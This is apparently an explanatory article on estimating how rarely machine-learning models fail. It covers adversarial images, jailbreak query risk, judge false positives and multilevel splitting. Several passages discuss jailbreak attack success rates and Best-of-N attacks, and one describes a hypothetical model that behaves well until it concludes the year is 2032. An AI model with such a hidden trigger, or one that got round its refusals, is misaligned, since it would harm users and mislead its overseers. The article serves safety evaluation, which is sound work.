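# Adversarial Examples as Rare Events: Estimating the Probability That a Model Fails

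## Adversarial inputs and the probability of failure

An adversarial input makes a machine-learning model fail even though the model handles ordinary inputs of the same kind well. Most research aims to find such inputs or to train models to withstand them. A smaller body of work estimates how common failures are. This involves choosing a distribution of inputs or replies, defining what counts as a failure, and estimating the probability that a random draw fails. That probability may be one in a million or one in a billion, which is the main reason it is hard to estimate.

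### Classifiers, language models and how they fail

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given an image of a handwritten digit, a neural-network classifier computes ten numbers called logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the largest logit. None of these steps is random, so the same image always gets the same label.

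To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a correctly classified image of a digit and changes its pixels slightly, so that the classifier's label changes but a person would still see the same digit. A common measure of the change is the largest difference in any single pixel's value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 means that no pixel may change by more than a tenth of the full range. The images within the limit form a region around the original that researchers call a ball, although under this measure it is a cube.

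A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The model then samples the next token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the largest logit, so its output is deterministic, like a classifier's. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce a vast number of different replies. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation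 via Iterative Unalignment*).

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. Unlike an adversarial image, it need not be a slightly changed version of an existing input. Researchers also have to classify replies as harmful or not, and they usually use another model, called the judge, to do this.

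Some researchers estimate the probability of failure by drawing inputs at random and running the model deterministically, while others fix one prompt and sample the model's replies. The two approaches differ little mathematically, because one can treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input. The difference matters a lot in practice, however, because a prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts will usually pass a test that samples only one reply.

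### Existence, distance and probability

Formal verification tries to prove whether a model has a failing input within some allowed region. A proof that none exists is the strongest assurance available, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network. Attack search, which uses optimisation or trial and error to look for a single failing input, takes less computation, but it can only prove that a failing input exists, not that there are none. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists "no adversarial example exists" and "the attack found none" as separate criteria.

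A second quantity is the distance from an ordinary input to the nearest failing one. It is more informative than a yes or no, since a classifier that fails only after large changes to the input is harder to fool than one that fails after tiny changes. But it depends only on the nearest failing input, so it gives little information about how many others there are.

The remaining question is how probable failure is under a stated distribution, such as one that makes every image in the ball equally likely. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) compares adversarial robustness, which requires the same prediction everywhere in the ball, with probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a random change within the ball leaves the prediction unchanged. The failure probability is one minus the probabilistic robustness.

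The distance to the nearest failing input and the probability of failure can rank classifiers differently. Suppose that classifier A has a failing image at distance 0.02 from the original, but failing images make up only one part in 10¹² of the ball of radius 0.1. Classifier B has no failing image closer than 0.08, but one image in a hundred in the same ball fails. B is safer when measured by distance, even though its probability of failure in the ball is ten orders of magnitude higher.

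Which ranking to use depends on who supplies the inputs. A is clearly preferable if the changes come from dirt on a lens or noise in a sensor, but B may be better if someone is deliberately searching for failures. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought the probability measure to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, and acknowledged that the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are when the adversary is effective. An attacker may even be able to find failing inputs when the set of all such inputs has probability exactly zero under the chosen distribution. A low failure probability therefore applies only to that distribution and does not guarantee security against a determined attacker.

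### Why very small probabilities matter

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, and users send it a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1 per day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The example comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which rounds the chance of at least one failure in a day to 1. The paper multiplies the number of queries by the probability that each fails. This gives the expected number of failures, and it approximates the chance of at least one failure only when the result is well below 1. At an average of one failure a day, that chance reaches 95% over three days and 99.9% over a week, assuming that queries fail independently. If failures cluster, because many people paste in the same bad prompt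 on the same afternoon, fewer days will have failures, but those days will have more of them. The average of one a day holds whether or not failures are independent.

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, a point Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) make with rounder numbers in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Even a one-in-a-billion behaviour would occur two or three times a day.

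Published tests sample far fewer replies than a widely used model gives in deployment. Angell and colleagues ran a large test by the standards of published evaluations. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. That makes about 3.1 million replies per model, or a little under two minutes of ChatGPT's traffic. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave one reply per request at temperature 0, the judge marked the reply harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 sampled replies per request, the judge marked at least one reply harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

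Some of those hits may be the judge's mistakes. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit on 63% of requests after 10,000 replies to each. But for another model, Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests had a hit after that many replies, so the judge's error rate on its replies is at most about two in 100,000. If the judge errs about as often on Llama's replies, most of the hits are real.

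Small failure probabilities matter because models process many inputs, and also because those inputs can change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, argue that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more common in deployment, either because an attacker picks them or because the world has changed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that rarity is often relative. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the extreme example of a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032. Such a model would almost never fail on today's documents but would nearly always fail in 2032.

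A listener asked Hilton why a failure probability measured on an ordinary distribution should be any guide to an adversarial one. If a shift makes no input more than a thousand times as likely as before, the failure probability can rise at most a thousandfold, so a sufficiently low estimate still offers some protection. But that limit doesn't apply to an attacker who finds one failing prompt and sends it repeatedly. Hilton answered that adversarial training, in which developers search for failing inputs and train the model on them, faces the same difficulty, because someone still has to imagine the situations in which the model might fail. He suggested deliberately widening the distribution. A tester who cannot write a convincing newspaper article from 2032 could randomise the names and details, in the hope that some of the possible articles would convince the model. The failure probability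 under that distribution would be tiny but above zero, and a good enough estimator would detect it.

### Why counting failures is too slow

The obvious estimator is naive sampling: draw n times independently from the distribution, count the failures, and divide by n. Each draw contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

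√((1 − p) / (np)),

a formula that Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, derives for the failure of buildings and bridges. When p is small this is close to 1/√(np), and np is just the number of failures one expects to see. So an accuracy of 10% takes about a hundred observed failures, however rare the failure is. At p = 10⁻⁴ that means a million draws, and at p = 10⁻⁶ it means 10⁸. If a reply runs to 500 tokens, 10⁸ replies are 50 billion tokens, all spent on a single prompt, and the judge still has to read every reply.

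The formula does not include the number of pixels or tokens in the input or the shape of the failing region, so neither directly affects the accuracy of naive sampling. Beck and Zuev (2015) note in *Rare Event Simulation* that the region could be as irregular as a fractal without affecting the accuracy. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated runs. For these reasons, researchers who have enough compute for naive sampling use it to check their faster methods.

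With too few draws, the estimate is usually zero even when the model can fail. If p = 10⁻⁶, for example, 10,000 draws give an estimate of exactly zero about 99 times in 100, and the other time the estimate is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Wu and Hilton observe that when p is far below 1/n, where n is the number of draws, the estimate cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In an experiment by Webb and colleagues, even ten billion naive draws found no failing inputs in 8 of 172 cases in which they existed.

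A run without failures can still be used to bound the probability of failure. If the true probability is p, the chance that n draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. Zero failures in n draws therefore gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists apply this rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used similar reasoning for self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

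| True or claimed failure probability | Draws for a 10% relative error | Failure-free draws for a 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 billion |

Bounding a failure probability takes about one-thirtieth as many runs as measuring it, but the bound is weak. A developer who sees no failures in a million runs can claim a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻⁶. A model at that limit would still fail three times a day on average if it received a million queries daily.

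### Two faster methods

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the proposal, so the average still estimates the original failure probability.

Multilevel splitting defines a series of increasingly strict conditions, ending in failure, and estimates the probability of meeting each one given that the previous one was met. The product of these probabilities is the failure probability. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million, and each step takes few samples to estimate.

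Both methods are much older than neural networks. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann, Nicholas Metropolis and their collaborators developed random sampling as a computing method to study how neutrons diffuse. Multilevel splitting followed in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris used it to analyse the transmission of particles; *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) also credits work from the same period on the shapes of polymer molecules. Beck and Zuev tentatively trace importance sampling to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Andrew Marshall. Structural engineers later faced the same problem with tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes, where a single sample can require a long computer simulation of the whole structure. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck devised Subset Simulation for these engineers, a form of splitting that chooses its intermediate levels as it runs. Engineers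 have since considered failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

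## Writing an attack as a threshold event

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate the probability that a random quantity reaches a threshold. To use them on adversarial inputs, a tester has to write the probability of failure as P(S ≥ γ), where the score S rises as the model comes closer to failing and γ is the threshold for failure. The tester must decide what varies at random, how to compute the score and where to set the threshold. For a language model, the tester must also choose a judge. Two testers who make different choices can get very different probabilities for the same model, even if neither makes a mistake.

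### Random inputs, deterministic model

Webb and colleagues start from one image x′ and let c be the label that the classifier gives it. If zᵢ(x) is the logit of class i for an image x, their score is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)],

which is the largest rival logit minus the logit of the original class. Suppose that a handwritten 3 gets a logit of 7.1 for "3", and that the next largest logit is 5.0, for "8". The score is then −2.1. If some noise brings the two logits to 7.0 and 6.9, the score rises to −0.1 and the label is still 3, but only just. At zero a rival class has caught up. The failure probability is

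P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx,

where p is the input distribution, for instance uniform over the ball around x′, and 1{...} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The score defines the same event as a record of whether the label changed, but it also measures how close a correctly labelled image came to failing. Multilevel splitting needs this measure to rank images that have not failed yet.

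The same construction works for other networks. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that chooses among five steering decisions to keep an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft. Each of ten safety properties gets its own function s, which is zero or more when the network violates the property. They add that the input distribution could give extra weight to situations where a violation does the most damage, so that the result would measure risk rather than a plain frequency.

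Wu and Hilton write the problem for any model M, any distribution D of inputs and any yes-or-no property C of the output, as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. In their experiments M is a small language model at temperature 0, and the property is that its next token is a chosen token t:

P(M(x) = t) = P(M_t(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every i ≠ t),

where Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i. The score here is the logit of t minus the largest other logit. An image classifier fails when any rival class overtakes the original one, whereas here one particular token has to beat more than 48,000 others.

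Wu and Hilton draw each token of the prompt independently from a list specific to its position. Their eight distributions include strings of hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Few users type anything like this, but one can calculate the exact probability of every prompt, which importance sampling needs for its weights. The target tokens are rare but harmless, so the experiments test the estimators rather than a model's safety.

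Scoring whole replies brings the event closer to what a developer would worry about. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw a short list of Gaussian random numbers and convert it into a prompt through a fixed mapping. They build the mapping from a second language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. The tested model replies at temperature 0, and the score is a property of the reply, such as its length in tokens. The failure is a reply that exceeds a set length and wastes computation. Changing the second model changes the prompts and therefore the probability, so the researchers describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

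### One prompt, random replies

A tester can avoid inventing an input distribution by fixing the prompt and letting the model sample its reply. Angell and colleagues define the query risk of a prompt c as

Q(c) = P(h(x; c) = 1), with the reply x drawn from the model given c,

where h is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Many judges give a grade first. The one that Angell and colleagues use for harmful requests gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. Liu and colleagues keep the grade in the formula and estimate P(R(x) ≥ γ), where R is the graded score. The two definitions agree whenever the verdict is just the grade with a cutoff.

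A criterion with several parts can also be written as a threshold event. Angell and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic, meaning that it agrees excessively with the user, only if another model grades it at least 50 out of 100 on both sycophancy and coherence. This is equivalent to using the smaller of the two grades as the score and requiring it to be at least 50.

Query risk depends on the sampling settings as well as the prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and sampled 49 replies per request under each. Except at the highest temperatures, the success rate of a single reply, averaged over requests, was about 20% whatever the settings. But the query risks of individual requests changed with temperature. As it rose, many fell, while others increased slightly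 from practically zero.

### Counting the prompts above a risk level

To capture such differences, one can put a threshold on the query risk itself and estimate the share of prompts that exceed it:

P(Q(c) > τ), with the prompt c drawn from a distribution of prompts.

There are now two thresholds. The cutoff γ on a reply's grade determines whether the reply is harmful, and the cutoff τ on a probability determines whether a prompt is dangerous.

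Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept, which is its subject, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. They call a prompt with a harmful concept a jailbreak if the total probability of all the model's possible harmful replies is at least p, or in other words, if its query risk is at least p. They argue that p should be very small, because an attacker needs about 1/p calls on average to get one harmful reply. Choosing p = 0.001 therefore means assuming an attacker who is willing to send the same prompt a thousand times.

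Published attack success rates often depend on an unstated threshold of this kind. If a prompt has query risk Q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which is close to 0 when Q is far below 1/K and close to 1 when Q is far above it. A success rate that allows K attempts per prompt is therefore roughly the share of prompts with a query risk above 1/K. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for its own method, with 392 replies per request, and 31% for an existing attack, with one reply per request. With 392 replies, even a request with a query risk of 1% succeeds 98% of the time, so the two percentages do not show which method is better.

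Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, consider the probability of single replies instead of their total probability. Their "jailbreak oracle" problem is to decide whether the model can give a reply that the judge marks as a jailbreak and that has probability at least τ(n), given the prompt and sampling settings, where n is the reply's length in tokens. The answer is either "Sat", with such a reply, or "Unsat". At temperature 0 the problem is trivial because there is only one reply to check.

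The threshold has to depend on length because every long reply is improbable. If each token has probability 0.8, a reply of 100 tokens has probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 500 tokens about 10⁻⁴⁸. Lin and colleagues therefore set τ(n) = ε × L(n), where the user chooses ε and L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens across replies of at least n tokens sampled from the model.

The oracle can return Unsat for a prompt with high query risk and Sat for one with low query risk. Suppose that all replies to a prompt have the same length, and that the model gives one fixed refusal with probability 0.7 and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over a million harmful replies. L(n) is then about 0.7² = 0.49. With ε = 10⁻⁴ the threshold is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, but each harmful reply has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the oracle returns Unsat even though nearly a third of replies are harmful. Now suppose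 that a second prompt gets the refusal with probability 0.9998 and a single harmful reply with probability 0.0002. The threshold is about 10⁻⁴, so the oracle returns Sat, although the query risk is 1,500 times lower. The query risk is the better measure for a developer who wants to know how often users will see harmful replies. The oracle is more suitable when the harm comes from one exact text, such as a leaked password.

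### An example with a thousand prompts

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 prompts, of which 999 have a query risk of 10⁻⁶ and one has a query risk of 0.3. The most likely reply to each is a refusal, and this is also what the model produces at temperature 0. A deterministic test then finds no failures at all. The average query risk is

(999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3) / 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴,

and more than 99% of it comes from the one bad prompt. The share of prompts above τ = 0.1 is one in 1,000. The table compares this with a test set in which every prompt has a query risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

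| Quantity | 999 prompts at 10⁻⁶, one at 0.3 | All 1,000 prompts at 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at temperature 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average query risk | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of prompts above τ = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Share of prompts above τ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chance of a harmful reply in ten tries at the worst prompt | 97% | 0.3% |

If users pick prompts evenly from the list, the two cases produce the same number of harmful replies. An attacker who knows the worst prompt will do far better in the first case. Measured by the share of risky prompts, the first case looks less safe than the second when τ is 0.1 and much safer when τ is 10⁻⁴.

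The share of prompts with a query risk above τ cannot exceed the average query risk divided by τ. Here, that means at most 3 prompts in 1,000 can have a query risk above 0.1. Sampling one reply per prompt would be a poor way to find the bad prompt, because it would produce no harmful reply about 70% of the time.

### What the input distribution leaves out

The average is 3 × 10⁻⁴ when all the prompts are equally common. For the same model, it falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ if users send the bad prompt only once in a million messages, and rises to 0.3 if an attacker sends only that prompt.

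A simplified image classifier shows how poorly uniform noise in the ball represents an attacker. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of a digit image, with weights of equal size w but mixed signs, and each pixel may change by at most ε. Under uniform noise the changes mostly cancel, and the score moves by a standard deviation of εw√(784/3), or about 16εw. An attacker shifts every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the score, so the changes add up and the score rises by 784εw, or about 48 standard deviations. If the image starts 10 standard deviations away from failing, noise makes it fail with a probability below 10⁻²³, while the attacker needs only about a fifth of the permitted change. Real networks are not linear, but the same thing happens to them to the extent that they behave almost linearly within a small ball.

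Prompts have no natural "ball" of similar requests, and small changes in wording can change the risk enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to make the rewrites adversarial. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated query risk was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst rewrite. A low query risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk will be low when someone else words the same request differently.

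Some requests on the list may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that one asked about using adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers all ten would have a failure rate of 100%, even though only one answer would clearly break the policy. They recommend that testers state in advance what counts as success, which distribution of requests they have in mind, and what the attacker may do.

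### Judge errors larger than the probability

Let α be the true probability of a harmful reply. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected share of replies that the judge flags as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where the true-positive rate TPR is the share of harmful replies that it flags and the false-positive rate FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Take α = 10⁻⁶, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 10⁻⁴, which would be an excellent judge by ordinary standards. It flags about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ of replies. The estimate is a hundred times too high, and some 99% of the flags are false. Drawing more samples only makes the wrong number more precise. The trouble starts at much higher probabilities, too. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), when 0.1% of items break the rules and the FPR is also 0.1%, about half of the detections are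 false.

Missed failures matter much less here. A judge that misses one harmful reply in ten lowers the estimate by 10%, which is negligible when the question is whether the probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷.

One can solve the equation for α, which gives

α = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. For very rare failures it is close to useless, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose people check a million harmless replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged 100. The random error in that count is about 10, so the FPR is uncertain by 10⁻⁵, ten times the probability in question. Reading only the replies the judge flags takes people far less work. Among a million replies from the example, the judge flags about a hundred, of which about one will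 be a real failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. People labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, from four models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. These replies were harder to judge than an unfiltered sample because the first judge had already screened out the easy refusals, but flagged replies are the ones that enter a rare-event estimate. Best-of-N, which makes many slightly altered attempts and keeps the reply that looks most harmful, was the attack most affected by judging errors. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

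*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Sampling many replies was often less vulnerable to false positives than taking a single deterministic one, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies and the judge would have had to be wrong about all of them. Both findings are plausible, because a prompt with high query risk produces many flags, most of them real, while a lone flag on a prompt with a query risk of 10⁻⁶ is probably a mistake.

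Judges can also differ because they apply different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, to requests with an adversarial suffix. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator found more than twice as many successes against Llama 2 as against Llama 3, and another found the reverse, whereas a human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as OpenAI's moderation tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. The evaluators also defined success differently. The simplest one counts any reply without a refusal phrase, including an obviously joking piece of "fake news" that could not harm anyone. The human labels came from one person and may be wrong, but the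 disagreement among the evaluators doesn't depend on them.

### Moving the threshold

For an image classifier, the natural threshold is zero, where the label changes, but a scale of harmfulness or toxicity has no such point. Wan and colleagues had a judge grade replies from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With a judge that used a scale from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff changed the rate only slightly, from 5.6% to 6.2%, because that judge graded nearly every reply near one end of the scale.

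The threshold can have a larger effect in the tail. Liu and colleagues sampled about a million continuations of a children's story from a small language model and scored their toxicity. The share scoring at least 5 was 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering the threshold to 4 raised the share to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and lowering it to 3 raised it to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times the share at 5. The model was the same, but each threshold defines a different event, so changing the threshold between two versions of a model could hide a sixfold improvement or make one appear where there was none. If the score is graded, a tester can avoid much of this problem by reporting the probability at several thresholds.

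## Estimating a rare failure in steps: multilevel splitting

Even when none of 10,000 noisy images fools a classifier, some come closer to fooling it than others. Multilevel splitting keeps the closest ones, makes small random changes to copies of them, and repeats this until some images fool the classifier. It then estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions kept in each round, which are conditional probabilities.

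Webb and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks, starting from an algorithm that Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) presented in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities* and tested on a digital watermarking problem. The algorithm needs only the score of each input, so it works for networks of any size or structure.

### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of samples N, the fraction ρ that survives each round, the number M of random moves per round, and the smallest probability of interest, P_min. As before, a score of zero or more means failure.

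1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level L at the lowest score in the top fraction ρ. If that score is above zero, set L to zero.
3. Find the fraction of inputs that score at least L, and multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by this fraction.
4. If the running estimate is below P_min, stop and return zero.
5. If L is zero, stop and return the running estimate. The surviving inputs are all failures.
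6. Otherwise, discard the inputs that score below L, and pick N times at random from the survivors, with repeats.
7. Apply M random moves to each of the N inputs without letting its score fall below L, and go back to step 2.

With ρ = 0.1, step 6 leaves about ten copies of each survivor. Without the moves in step 7, the next round would only recount the same few inputs. These moves are a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed to have a chosen long-run distribution. Here, that is the original input distribution restricted to scores of at least L. For uniform noise in a ball, the algorithm changes the image slightly at random and accepts the new image if it is still inside the ball and still scores at least L. Otherwise, it keeps the old image. Each move usually requires running the model once to compute the new score, even if the new image is rejected.

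Tiny changes nearly always succeed but leave the copies close together, while large ones nearly always fall below the level. Webb and colleagues aimed for a success rate of about 23%. After each round, they halved the step size for inputs whose rate was lower and raised it by 2% for the others.

If no input in the ball fails, the true failure probability is zero, and without step 4 the algorithm would never stop, because the levels would keep rising towards the highest score that any input can reach. Each round multiplies the running estimate by at most 1, so once the estimate falls below P_min, it stays below. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 rounds to reach at ρ = 0.1. A positive result proves that a failing input exists, because the run ends with failing inputs, but a result of zero doesn't prove that there are none.

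### Error and cost

Take ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, and suppose that the true failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁷. In the first round the 1,000 highest-scoring images survive, which gives a factor of 0.1. The next five rounds also give 0.1 each, apart from random error in where the levels fall. In the seventh round about 3,000 of the 10,000 images have a score of zero or more, so the level stops at zero and the last factor is 0.3:

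0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

If the moves were perfect, each round would amount to naive sampling of a fairly common event. A factor P would then contribute (1 − P)/(NP) to the squared relative error, which is 9/10⁴ for a factor of 0.1 and about 2.3/10⁴ for a factor of 0.3. The relative error of the product is approximately

√((6 × 9 + 2.3) / 10⁴) ≈ 7.5%.

Nearly all the computation goes into the moves. Each of the six rounds makes 1,000 moves for each of 10,000 inputs, for a total of 6 × 10⁷ model runs. Naive sampling needs about 3 × 10⁸ runs for an error of 10%, and about 6 × 10⁸ to match the error of 7.5%.

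*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* proves that, when N is large, choosing the levels during the run gives the same error as knowing the best levels in advance. The proof also includes extra error terms for when the moved inputs still depend on where they started, so 7.5% is the best case.

| Failure probability | Model runs for splitting | Ideal relative error of splitting | Naive draws for a 10% error |
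|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁷ | 6.0% | 10⁶ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁷ | 7.5% | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁷ | 9.0% | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 10.4% | 10¹⁴ |

At a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, naive sampling still takes less compute than splitting, even if it has to match splitting's smaller error. At 10⁻¹², splitting takes about a millionth of the compute that naive sampling does. Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, naive sampling needs ten times as much compute, while splitting needs only one more round.

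Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, work out how the cost grows when the relative error ε is fixed. With many samples and perfect moves, and leaving aside the time spent sorting, splitting takes about

((ln p)² + ln(1/p)) / ε²

draws, compared with 1/(pε²) for naive sampling. For p = 10⁻⁹ and an error of 10%, that is 45,000 draws instead of 10¹¹. These are draws from the inputs above the current level, however, and nobody can usually make such a draw directly. If each one takes 1,000 moves, the 45,000 draws become 45 million model runs.

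### What Webb and colleagues found

In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used a network small enough to verify formally, so they knew which failures were possible. The network takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars on given trajectories will collide. It can violate 172 of the 500 properties they tested. With the settings of the worked example, splitting found violations of all 172, including the eight that ten billion naive draws had missed, and returned zero for the other 328.

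Splitting typically took about 3 seconds per property, while the ten billion naive draws took about 3 minutes. This comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage where failures are common, because a few thousand naive draws would have been enough there. The estimates are better evidence for splitting than the timings, because the two methods agreed closely on the properties that naive sampling could measure.

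The researchers then tested the method on small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the digits, 250 moves per round gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. The photographs have about four times as many input values and needed more moves for comparable accuracy. The dimension of the input therefore affects the amount of computation through the number of moves, even though it does not appear in the formula for the ideal error.

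The largest network tested was a DenseNet, an image classifier with many layers and about two million parameters, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Memory limited the method to N = 300 samples. A splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while five million naive draws took about an hour, and the two methods agreed where naive sampling found enough failures to compare. But five million draws can't measure a probability much below 10⁻⁶, so the agreement is only weak evidence that splitting is accurate for rarer failures. With 300 samples, the ideal relative error at 10⁻¹⁰ is about 55%, which is small enough to tell 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻⁸ but too large to detect a modest improvement between two versions of a network.

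Their last experiment tracked how the failure probability changed during training. They trained a digit classifier normally for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then for another 100 epochs with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that makes networks robust to small changes in the input. Over the first 50 epochs of this robust training, they raised the radius of the changes it defended against from 0.01 to 0.1. They estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

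At radius 0.1, most images were already robust before the network was trained against small changes. At 0.2, this training lowered the failure probability. At 0.3, robustness began to fall after about 20 epochs, so the training had made the network worse at handling larger changes. A test at the training radius alone would have missed this decline. The experiment covered only one network and 50 images, and other networks may behave differently.

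Wong and Kolter's method can also certify an image, by proving that no change within the radius alters its label. It needed too much memory to do this at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, or at 0.1 before epoch 32. Where both this method and splitting ran, they gave lower and upper bounds on the share of images that are truly robust. The certified share is the lower bound, because the method can't certify every robust image. The share for which splitting returned zero is the upper bound, because some of those images may have failures rarer than P_min.

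### When the moves are too slow

Bréhier and colleagues prove that with perfect moves the estimate is right on average for any number of samples, as long as the score varies continuously. In practice the moves are imperfect, which biases the estimate. This bias disappears only as the number of moves per round goes to infinity.

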